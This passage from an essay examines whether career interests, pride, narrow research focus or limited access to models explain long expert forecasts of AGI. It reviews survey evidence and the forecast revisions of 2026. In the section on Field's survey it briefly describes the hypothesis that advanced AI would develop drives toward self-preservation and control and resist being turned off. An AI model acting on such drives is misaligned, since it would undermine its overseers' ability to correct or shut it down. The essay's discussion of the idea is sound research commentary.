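People with a financial stake in AGI also differ from other forecasters in ways that might affect their forecasts. Company employees see unreleased models, so a correlation between owning shares and expecting AGI soon might be due to this extra information. They may also be younger than professors, talk to different people and use a looser definition of AGI. Some may not believe what they say in public. Christensen makes this point about politicians, whose statements on economics may reflect what their voters and donors want to hear. A motive that affects only public statements needs a different test from one that affects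 beliefs.

### Studies that could separate the explanations

Researchers could ask PhD students for their forecasts well before they apply for work, then ask again each year. If students who later joined AI companies had short forecasts from the beginning, self-selection would explain the gap. If their forecasts became shorter only after they joined, something about the workplace would be responsible. Comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed the same jobs would help, since both groups wanted to work there.

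LEAP follows the same people over time, but only about 27 of its experts worked at a leading laboratory, so it will probably record few such moves. A new job also changes a person's pay, colleagues and access all at once. To isolate the effect of money, researchers could compare employees' forecasts before and after dates when they can sell shares, because selling makes their wealth depend less on the company while their work stays the same. Researchers would still have to account for employees choosing whether to sell.

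A randomized trial would be the best test of whether access to frontier models changes forecasts. A funder could recruit academics who wanted to use the models heavily, choose half of them by lottery to get a year of generous access, and make the rest wait. Both groups would give their forecasts and reasons at the start and end of the year. If only the first group's forecasts moved, that would show that access affected them. The funder should not be an AI company, since gratitude might affect the answers. A trial with released models couldn't show what people learn from unreleased ones.

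If academics' forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 years, the trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of five years. It could need considerably fewer if it measured how far each person had moved from their forecast at the start of the year. If a small trial found no effect, that would be only weak evidence that there was none.

Paying for accuracy could show whether people believe what they say. In experiments published in 2015, John Bullock and colleagues asked Americans factual questions about politics and offered some of them small payments for correct answers. Payment sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, which suggests that many people had been expressing support for their party rather than reporting their beliefs. Researchers could ask professors and company employees for forecasts about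 the next year or two, and offer a randomly chosen subset of each group payment for accuracy. If payment shrank the gap between the groups, some of the gap would have come from people giving forecasts they didn't believe. If it didn't, both groups might believe their forecasts, but those beliefs could still be biased.

Paying people for accurate forecasts works less well for AGI itself. Few people will adjust a forecast today for a prize they might collect in 2050, and someone who expects AGI to make everyone rich or kill everyone has even less reason to care about the money.

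All of these studies would be more convincing if the critics registered their predictions before anyone collected data. A critic of long forecasts and a critic of short ones could each write down which group's forecasts would change, in which direction and by how much, and which results would make them withdraw the charge. They would then be committed to one outcome, unlike the biochemist Roberts, who had an explanation ready for either.

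## Do ego and career interests explain long forecasts?

Researchers have compared forecasts from groups with different things to lose, though nobody has yet run the studies that would best separate career interests from other influences. If pride and career worries lengthen forecasts, the groups with the most to lose should give the latest dates.

### Forecasts by profession

The broadest comparison comes from LEAP, in which Murphy and colleagues compared the forecasts of four groups (computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists). They compared every pair of groups on each forecast where a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. They concluded that the four groups expect much the same future, and that this casts doubt on the popular beliefs that economists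 are skeptical of AI progress and that AI companies' employees are especially optimistic.

Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results in 408 independent comparisons, somewhat fewer than the 32 found. But these comparisons weren't independent, because the same people answered many of the questions and often gave several numbers for each. A few unusual respondents could have produced the extra dozen. Any differences between the groups are also small compared with the disagreement among individuals. A quarter of the experts expected generative AI to assist with 9% or less of American work hours in 2030, and another quarter expected 30% or more.

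If professional pride had made the computer scientists cautious, the economists should have expected faster progress, because few economists have staked their reputations on a rival to large neural networks. There was no systematic sign that they did, which counts against the career explanation.

The public mostly expected slower progress than the experts did. This counts against the objection that economists and computer scientists may both be in denial because AGI would make their expertise worthless. If they were, people with less invested in being experts should expect faster progress. The median expert predicted that autonomous vehicles would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, compared with 12% for the median member of the public. For work hours assisted by generative AI, the figures were 18% and 10%. The public did give a slightly higher number than the experts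 for "rapid" AI progress (26% compared with 23%), but that was the confusing question about a future vote.

LEAP can't rule out a modest effect. Its first three surveys had no question about when AGI will arrive, and Murphy and colleagues warn that comparisons between subgroups have less statistical power. If the surveys had included that question, and the answers within each group had a standard deviation of 20 years, comparing LEAP's 76 computer scientists with its 76 industry staff would have had an 80% chance of detecting a nine-year gap but would usually have missed a five-year one.

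The labels are also broad. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. On the same assumptions, a comparison between those 20 and the computer scientists could reliably detect only a gap of about 14 years or more. Many of the other industry staff may have had no more at stake in AGI than a professor does. Some had probably been professors, because Murphy and colleagues classified people by their current workplace. Where citation counts were available, the industry respondents had a median of 9,100 citations, compared with 7,100 for the computer scientists.

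### Seniority, employer and region

A researcher who has spent thirty years on one method has more to lose than a PhD student, so if career interests matter, senior researchers should give later dates. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues found that neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on forecasts of high-level machine intelligence.

This is evidence against Hoskins's picture of laboratory heads stuck in the past, but it isn't decisive. The respondents had worked in their main area of AI for a median of only five years, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. The survey probably reached few of the people Hoskins had in mind, and those who answered may have been less defensive than those who ignored the email.

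AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) breaks the answers down by seniority in more detail, but only for a question about danger. At least a 5% chance of extremely bad effects from high-level machine intelligence, such as human extinction, was given by 57.8% of all respondents, 56.3% of those with at least 10,000 citations, and 48% of those with twenty or more years in their field. The longest-serving researchers might be a little less worried because they have more invested in the field, but this doesn't show that they expect AGI later, since someone can think AGI is both harmless and close.

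The comparison between academia and industry is also mostly about consequences. Both groups gave a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and industry researchers gave a slightly higher chance of an extremely good one (12.75%, compared with 10%). Grace and colleagues looked up the backgrounds of 369 randomly chosen respondents, including whether they worked in industry or academia. They report that most of these characteristics had minimal influence on beliefs about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive or how it would turn out, but they don't give separate dates for industry and academia. Industry researchers were only 61% as likely as average to respond.

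Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else. This was the one large difference in timing, and it has no obvious connection with careers. In the 2016 round the gap was larger, with Asian respondents expecting it in 30 years and North Americans in 74. Grace and colleagues don't offer an explanation. Perhaps the groups work in different specialties, understood the question differently, or grew up with different attitudes to technology.

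That result is a reason to be careful with all such comparisons, because it shows an 11-year gap between groups with no clear difference in what they stand to lose. If a survey found that professors gave dates 11 years later than company staff, many people would take the gap as proof of wounded pride.

### AGI specialists and other researchers

Some older surveys compared people who worked on AGI with other AI researchers. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

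| Group | People who answered | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees of AGI conferences | 72 | 2040 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek AI society | 26 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 | 2050 |

The AGI specialists gave the earliest date, as they did in Armstrong's corrected sorting of published predictions, and self-selection could again explain the gap. The most-cited researchers had the biggest reputations to protect, but their median date was the same as the Greek society's. This is slight evidence, since only 29 of the most-cited researchers and 26 of the society's members took part, but it doesn't favor the career explanation.

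The timing of these surveys is a bigger problem for Hoskins. Long forecasts were already normal in 2013, when large language models threatened nobody's career. In the 2016 ESPAI survey, four years before GPT-3, the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2061. That date barely changed until 2022 and moved much earlier only after ChatGPT, so forecasts became shorter as the threat to careers grew. Fear of scaling might have kept some people from shortening their forecasts further, but it can't be why the field's forecasts were long in the first place.

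### Do experts exempt their own jobs?

The title of Hoskins's essay suggests that AI experts always think their own jobs are safe for decades. ESPAI's results seem to support him. In 2016 the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI could replace truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053, with AI researchers several decades after surgeons. In 2023 the typical respondent still thought AI was unlikely to replace AI researchers within twenty years.

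Grace and colleagues also asked respondents in 2023 to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. "Computer and Mathematical" jobs were the most common answer, with 91 responses, followed by jobs in the life, physical and social sciences (77), healthcare practitioners and technicians (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39).

Only 91 people gave this answer, even if it looks like vanity. The next question, about full automation, got 774 answers. If about as many people named a last occupation, only around one in eight chose this category, which also includes mathematicians and software developers. Respondents had just answered a question about automating AI researchers, so the job would have been on their minds. There is also a reasonable argument for putting AI researchers near the end of the list, since someone has to keep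 improving the machines as long as there are jobs they can't do.

The respondents expected AI to do their work much sooner when the survey described it as a task. They gave a 50% chance that within 19 years AI could investigate a question in machine learning and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, and a 50% chance that it could replicate such a paper within 12. They gave the same chance that it could prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years. They therefore expected AI to do the main work of an AI researcher three years sooner than the main work of a mathematician. That difference may be noise, but people who thought their own work was uniquely difficult should have expected AI to do the mathematician's work first.

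Survey respondents also shortened their forecasts for their own job. Among those who named years, the average forecast for automating AI researchers moved about 22 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after Grace and colleagues excluded the most extreme answers. The forecast for surgeons moved six years closer, the one for retail salespeople three and a half, and the one for truck drivers barely changed. The forecast for AI researchers started much later, so it had more room to shorten. Still, if pride had been keeping it long, respondents should have been more reluctant to shorten it than the other three.

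In the version that asked for years, the question about AI researchers was the most skipped in the survey. About 10% of those who saw it didn't answer, compared with an average of 4% for other questions. Some may have skipped it out of discomfort, but the question was also hard, and some may have had no idea what to say.

Workers in other occupations also tend to expect automation to affect others more than themselves. In a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center, 65% of Americans expected that within fifty years robots and computers would do much of the work people do now, but 80% of workers expected their own jobs to still exist in their current form. In Pew surveys published in 2025, 64% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, but only 32% of workers expected it to mean fewer opportunities for themselves. Many of these workers could be right, because if AI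 eliminated a quarter of all jobs, three quarters of workers would keep theirs. Even so, AI researchers seem to share a very common habit, which we can explain without a special theory about their egos.

AI researchers may expect their own job to be automated last partly because of familiarity rather than bias. People know the awkward details of their own work, such as the experiment that fails for no obvious reason, but see only the outline of other people's. A survey could test this by asking both AI researchers and surgeons to forecast the automation of both jobs. If each group put its own job last, they would be exempting themselves. The researchers might just have been describing a harder job if surgeons also put AI research last.

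### Resistance to threatening ideas in other sciences

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because the opponents are convinced. If he was right, we should expect established AI researchers to resist for the rest of their lives the idea that scaling will produce AGI.

In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's claim against the reception of Darwin. They checked which of 67 British scientists had accepted by 1869, ten years after *On the Origin of Species*, that species evolve. Those who still rejected the idea were older on average, but age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance. Among those who accepted it, older scientists changed their minds about as quickly as younger ones.

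Age only roughly measures how much a scientist has invested in older ideas, but if that investment decided what scientists believed, age should have mattered more than it did. Religion, specialty, friendship with Darwin and the evidence itself could all have contributed to the remaining differences in belief. ESPAI did not find an effect of time in the field, which fits this fairly well.

Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin found stronger support for a version of Planck's claim in 2019. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, and compared their fields with similar fields whose eminent scientists had survived. After a scientist died, that scientist's collaborators published less in the field. Researchers who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more, drew on different earlier work, and were unusually likely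 to produce highly cited papers. An early death usually has nothing to do with the state of the field, so this is much better evidence of cause and effect than a survey comparison.

Few of the stars were running journals or sitting on funding panels when they died, so most weren't blocking newcomers directly. Azoulay and his colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the leader of a field. The stars themselves may have had excellent reasons for their views. The study shows that eminent people affect which ideas others pursue, but it doesn't show that career interests distort what they themselves believe.

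In AI, such an effect could help either side. Before about 2012, most of the field dismissed neural networks, and the few people working on them had trouble getting attention. Now most of the stars are people who succeeded with neural networks, and a young researcher with a rival method might reasonably hesitate to challenge them. If so, the pressure today falls mainly on critics of scaling. The field might then overlook good alternatives to current methods, which could delay AGI, or overlook good arguments for a long forecast.

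Neither study was about forecasting. A naturalist in 1865 had to decide whether a theory explained fossils and pigeons he could examine, whereas an AI researcher has to guess how far a trend will continue. Someone can accept every published result about scaling and still expect the trend to stop short of AGI.

### Experts who changed their minds

Some experts have described their own resistance. In an August 2023 essay on the psychological side of confronting catastrophic risks from AI, Yoshua Bengio wrote that he had come across the arguments for such risks years earlier but had not taken them very seriously. He thought part of the reason was emotional, because researchers want to feel good about their work and find it painful to think that it might do great harm.

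Bengio's account of his own bias deserves some weight, since people rarely accuse themselves of it. But he had mainly resisted the idea that AI was dangerous, and he shortened his forecast because ChatGPT was far more capable than he had expected. He had thought human-level AI was at least decades away, but by the summer of 2023 he thought it would probably come within 5 to 20 years.

Bengio's essay may also be an example of a habit Gilbert and Mulkay noticed in biochemists, who explained beliefs they considered correct by evidence and beliefs they considered mistaken by psychology. Someone who has changed sides can explain his own former view the same way. Bengio explained his new view by what ChatGPT could do and his old one partly by his feelings. He may be right about both, but his old view also had evidence behind it, including decades in which AI repeatedly fell short of expectations.

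Geoffrey Hinton also shortened his forecast. He told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer did. That month he gave a new range of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

Neither man is a good test of Hoskins's main claim, because scaling didn't threaten either career. Both had helped develop the method that companies were scaling, so a short forecast made their life's work look more important. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, is a better test. He had spent decades on programs that modeled how people make analogies, and had often criticized systems based on neural networks as shallow. In a 2023 interview he said that recent progress had undermined some of his deepest beliefs and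 made him feel diminished. His pride was clearly hurt, but he changed his mind anyway. One person can't show how most researchers in his position respond, but his case does show that hurt pride doesn't always lead to a long forecast.

Many more people revised their forecasts in November 2026, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Readers could not check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

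Two weeks later, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for the news site Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, covered the revisions in more detail. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had argued in 2025 that AGI was not imminent, now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, whose timelines others in the AI safety community had relied on, expected very rapid progress very soon. Many others remained skeptical.

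METR gave these people new evidence without changing what most of them stood to gain or lose, so their stakes can't explain why their forecasts moved. But those stakes could still have affected the forecasts all along. Suppose pride adds ten years to whatever date the evidence suggests to a professor. If new evidence moves that date from 2060 to 2040, her forecast will move from 2070 to 2050. An unbiased colleague's forecast would also move by twenty years, but hers will still be ten years too late.

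Pride could also make people slow to revise their forecasts. Mowshowitz complained that many of the November changes looked like people making up for an earlier failure to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving, and he asked why anyone had needed METR to confirm it. People may have discounted the companies' statements because the companies profit from such claims. That would be reasonable, even though it delayed a correction in this case. The delay would then have come from suspicion of the companies' motives rather than from the forecasters' own motives.

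People with no obvious reason to want AGI to be far off have also underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her January 2026 forecast of how long a software task AI could complete by the end of the year. The measure is the time a human expert would need for a task that the best model completes about half the time. It was about five hours when she made the forecast, and her median prediction was 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra already thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. She has spent years working on AI risk, so if her career biased her at all, it should have made her expect faster progress.

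AI 2027 provides a test of pride among people with short forecasts, since Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors named the famous scenario after a year. According to FutureSearch, which worked with them on the original timeline forecast, they first moved away from that year. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032, partly because progress had been slightly slower than expected. In April they published a major update after the length of tasks that AI could complete began doubling every four months.

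Then in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the acceleration METR had found was very unexpected. They now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. If pride had controlled their forecasts, they would have stayed at 2027 instead of moving later when progress seemed slow and earlier when it seemed fast.

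These stories are a biased sample. An expert who abandons a long forecast may write an essay or talk to a reporter, while one who looks at the same evidence and keeps a median of 2060 usually does neither. Admitting a mistake is also easier when many respected colleagues are doing it at the same time. We can't tell from the public confessions how many researchers have refused to change their minds out of pride.

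### What the comparisons measure

The survey results above all compare people by profession, seniority, region or specialty. None of them measured ego or what respondents would lose if AGI came soon. Group membership is a poor substitute because people in the same department can have very different stakes. For example, one computer science professor may study large language models and benefit from advances in them, while a colleague has spent twenty years on a rival method.

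Comparing group averages could hide a real effect. If scaling threatened the work of 30% of academic computer scientists, and wounded pride added ten years to each of those scientists' forecasts, the average for all academic computer scientists would rise by only three years. That difference is probably too small for a comparison the size of LEAP's to detect.

A better survey would ask researchers how much of their work would lose its value if scaling succeeded, and compare the forecasts of people in the same field who gave different answers. It should also ask for the technical reasons behind their forecasts, because someone who has worked on a rival method for twenty years may know about real weaknesses in current systems. Even this survey would not measure how much the possible loss bothers researchers, and those it bothers most may be the least willing to say so.

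## Does a narrow research focus explain long forecasts?

A researcher can forecast too late a date for AGI simply because she sees only a small part of AI in her work, even if her pride isn't wounded. Critics who say this usually mean one of three things, and each leads to different predictions.

| What critics say | What we should find if they are right |
|---|---|
| Specialists see the obstacles in their own area and miss progress elsewhere | They expect their own area's problems to last longer than outsiders do, and results from other areas surprise them |
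| Specialists extrapolate from the slow years in which they trained | They fail to notice that progress has sped up, and those who trained earlier give later dates |
| Specialists haven't read the arguments about advanced AI | People who know the arguments give earlier dates, and people who read them for the first time shorten their forecasts |

### Obstacles in one's own area

A specialist who thinks only about the obstacles in her own area won't necessarily expect AGI late. Suppose AGI requires solutions to ten unrelated problems, each with a 50% chance of being solved by 2040. A specialist who considered only her own problem would give AGI a 50% chance by 2040. The chance that all ten are solved by then is about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰), so her forecast would be much too early.

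A narrow focus is more likely to make a forecast too late if the problems are connected. If one general method is solving problem after problem, its success with images suggests that it may soon work on language, and a language researcher who doesn't follow research on images will miss that sign. Believers in scaling see the past decade roughly this way. But a critic who dismisses specialists because scaling will solve their problems is assuming what is in dispute, which violates Christensen's rule of Independence.

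In 2019 and early 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford, interviewed 25 experts about what might stop deep learning from matching average adults at the thinking that paid work requires. Fifteen worked in machine learning or computer science, and the rest were psychologists, philosophers, mathematicians, neuroscientists and an engineer. Together they named 40 limitations. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) lists many of these, including grammar, reading comprehension, mathematical reasoning, common sense, causal reasoning, learning from little data, and learning continually as new data arrives.

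The experts were divided on five questions:

- Do neural networks form abstract concepts?
- Do they generalize well enough from their training data?
- Can they build models of cause and effect, and do they need to?
- Will long-term planning emerge if their training environment is complex enough?
- Do they need to learn by acting in the real world, and can they?

Optimists thought the basic ideas might already exist, and that most of the remaining progress could come from more data and computing power. Pessimists thought essential ideas were missing. Each group believed its own view better accounted for the uncertainty.

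The pessimists Cremer interviewed don't sound especially narrow. They often drew on what they knew about animal intelligence, and one complained that the optimists ignored what researchers had learned about cognition and language. Cremer chose her experts to cover a wide range of arguments, not to represent the field. She also adapted her questions to each person's expertise, so if they mostly named obstacles from their own areas, her questions may be the reason. She didn't ask for dates, so her interviews can't show whether narrower experts have longer forecasts.

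Some of the obstacles disappeared soon after the interviews, which ended shortly before OpenAI announced GPT-3. Language models now write grammatical sentences and follow long stories easily, and AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Other obstacles have lasted longer. In 2025 Ilya Sutskever still described neural networks' generalization as "inadequate", according to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*. The experts described the systems of 2020 fairly accurately, but it would have been hard to tell then which weaknesses would be gone in three years.

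Long forecasts may not come from knowledge of particular obstacles. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues asked about 39 specific tasks, and respondents gave most of them at least even odds of becoming feasible within ten years. Yet they put high-level machine intelligence 24 years away. For the 32 tasks also in the 2022 survey, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, while the date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. If respondents had based the larger forecast on obstacles they knew about, the two shifts might have been closer in size. This evidence is only suggestive, because each respondent saw just four of the tasks and the list may have left out the hardest obstacles.

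### Experts with one big idea

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether narrow thinkers make worse forecasts. He collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*).

The better forecasters differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking, not in their qualifications, political ideology or access to classified information. Tetlock called experts "hedgehogs" if they applied one favorite idea to many subjects, and "foxes" if they combined many ideas and sources. The foxes did slightly better than random guessing. The hedgehogs did worse, and were much more likely to call an outcome "certain" or "impossible".

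This finding doesn't count against AI specialists as such, because a specialist isn't necessarily a hedgehog. A researcher can spend her whole career on robot hands and still think like a fox about when AGI will arrive. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book about the study, Collins notes that experts were no more or less accurate when forecasting within their own specialty. Years of experience made no difference either.

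Tetlock's result is a better reason to distrust confidence. A professor who is certain that AGI requires a theory of the brain and an executive who is certain that it requires only more computing power are both hedgehogs. The result may not fully apply to AI, because Tetlock asked about politics and economics, such as elections, inflation and the chance of war in Korea. Computing power has changed much more steadily than politics has, so one good idea about a trend might be more useful for forecasting AI.

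### Memories of slower progress

Grace and colleagues also asked ESPAI respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, and whether progress in that area had been faster in the first or second half of their time there. Most said the second half. This counts against the claim that specialists fail to notice acceleration, at least in their own areas.

But respondents had spent a median of only five years in their area, so they were typically comparing roughly 2018 to 2020 with 2021 to 2023, and few can have trained when neural networks barely worked. That also limits what we can learn from the lack of a link between time in the field and forecasts.

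A researcher also can't work out a forecast just from noticing that progress has sped up. Suppose she thinks AGI is 100 steps from where AI stood when she started work ten years ago. The field took 5 steps in her first five years and 10 in the next five, so 85 remain. If she expects the field to continue at its recent speed, AGI is about 42 years away. If she expects the speed to keep doubling every five years, AGI is about 12 years away. She would give the same answer to the ESPAI question in both cases.

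Another of the survey's questions is relevant to Hoskins's claim that experts don't count engineering as real progress. Respondents estimated how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. They thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have reduced it least. People who dismissed scaling as mere engineering would be unlikely to rate computing so highly. The differences between inputs were modest, though, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered 0% or 100%.

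Extrapolating from the past isn't necessarily a mistake either. In Tetlock's study, simple rules that predicted more of the same slightly outperformed the average expert. Choosing which trend to extend is the hard part. Someone who extends growth in benchmark scores will probably expect AGI sooner than someone who extends growth in how much work companies trust AI to do unsupervised.

### Researchers who haven't read the arguments

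Field examined whether experts who doubt that AI is dangerous know the arguments that it is. He emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

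Respondents rated how well they knew several AI safety concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Just 8% knew much about coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

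Field found two clusters of beliefs about AI. In the "AI as controllable tool" view, future AI will have no goals of its own, people can always turn it off, and others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. In the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AI will develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. People with the tool view tended to know less about safety concepts. For example, 41% of those less familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept well or fairly well.

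Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

The influence could also run the other way, since a researcher who finds AI catastrophe implausible has little reason to read about it, just as few astronomers study astrology. People who already worry about AI are more likely to become safety researchers and learn the field's vocabulary, and including them in the sample probably strengthened the correlation. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives toward self-preservation and control, though far fewer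 knew the term "instrumental convergence".

Field also ran a small experiment, a better test of whether reading the arguments changes minds. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention AGI or human extinction. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading, and none of the passages had a statistically significant effect on their ratings.

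This doesn't show that the arguments are unpersuasive. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage, and the reading took less than five minutes. A month of reading the best books on the subject might have a larger effect.

Even a strong effect on beliefs about risk wouldn't be much evidence about long forecasts, because Field didn't ask when respondents expected AGI. The "timelines" in his survey are when they wanted it built, and those with the tool view tended to want it sooner. The statement closest to a forecast was "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed with it. But two people who expect AGI in 2045 could easily disagree about whether to worry now.

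On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics gave that statement an average of 3.18, industry researchers 2.93 and safety researchers 1.86. There were only about ten safety researchers, and self-selection could explain their lower average.

The 2023 ESPAI survey found a similar pattern. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues warn that thinking more about a subject may improve predictions, but people may also think about it more because they are already worried.

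Many AI researchers, in turn, attribute concerns about future AI risks largely to misunderstanding of AI research. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far such misunderstanding explained people's concerns, about 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Field's survey gives this view a little support, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning concepts.

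### Narrow knowledge as evidence

A specialist who understands one obstacle well may be right to give a long forecast, even if she knows little about the rest of AI. AGI has to be able to do nearly all cognitive work, so one unsolved problem could delay it however fast everything else improves.

A specialist's opinion matters most if many other abilities depend on solving the problem she studies. Cremer and Whittlestone propose looking for such problems and treating progress on them as an early warning. One of their examples is flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge in a form that a system can easily retrieve and revise. They argue that continual learning, reinterpreting old data and carrying out long plans all depend on it. If they are right, a researcher who has studied memory for twenty years may know more about when AGI will arrive than someone who follows every new benchmark.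 She should also expect AGI much sooner if that problem is solved. If she names a new obstacle every time an old one is overcome and never changes her date, her critics have a better case that her narrow focus explains her long forecast.

People who expect AGI soon can have a narrow research focus too. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that deep learning researchers treat all problems as alike and think they need only collect more examples. Researchers can often define a right answer in Sutton's examples, they argued, but a team of data scientists working on car financing struggled even to decide what their model should predict.

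Narayanan and Kapoor also suggested that people who had worked on neural networks through decades of skepticism had learned to dismiss every skeptic. This is much the same mistake Hoskins sees in older professors, since both groups would be judging the present by what they experienced earlier in their careers.

The essay predates ChatGPT, and AI now does many more kinds of work. But its warning about benchmarks still applies to forecasts of AGI based mainly on results in coding and mathematics. Answers in those fields are much easier to grade than work in teaching, management or law, so the results may be a poor guide to how well AI will do those jobs. If skill at coding lets AI speed up its own development, as many people with short forecasts expect, their narrow focus is justified, just as the memory researcher's would be if AGI depended on memory.

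If people expect AGI to arrive late because they fail to see progress, they should be worse at predicting benchmark scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. One year is a short test, but the result suggests that people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

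## Do lack of money and lack of access explain long forecasts?

Some people who connect long forecasts with underfunding mean that academics expect AGI to arrive late because they can't afford frontier models and companies don't show them the newest ones, as Hoskins argued in 2023. Others mean that AGI will arrive late because too little money goes to the research it requires. The first claim explains why a long forecast might be wrong, but the second is a reason it might be right, even if the forecaster had free use of the best model.

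Lack of money and lack of access are easy to confuse. A neuroscientist who says that AGI is forty years away and that her field is short of money may use frontier models every day and think they lack something her field could supply. A critic who hears her may still conclude that she lacks access to them.

### What universities can afford

Companies have much more computing power than universities. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that companies had built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found that as the gap in computing power widened, purely academic teams became rarer in research that needs a lot of computing, especially research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Besiroglu and colleagues expect universities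 to play a smaller part in developing and scrutinizing such models. Companies also hired many of the people who would have done this work, so computing power may not be the only cause of the decline in academic research. According to Ahmed and his colleagues, about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004.

Academics can still train more than many people assume. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed academics about their computing resources and then measured what such resources could do. It found that four GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, could reproduce a language model called Pythia-1B in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days. But even GPT-3, which dates from 2020, has about 175 times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and trained on a similar amount of text. At the same rate,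 those four chips would need more than eight years to train GPT-3, even if it fit in their memory.

Most academics therefore can't run the most direct test of scaling, which is to train a much larger model and see what improves. This should make them less certain about AGI, but it should not obviously make their forecasts later. A researcher who can't check whether a trend will continue has no more reason to expect it to stop than to speed up.

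The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Companies built only about a ninth of the largest models in 2010, and Müller and Bostrom's surveys show that long forecasts were already normal soon afterwards, while academics were still at the frontier.

### What academics can use now

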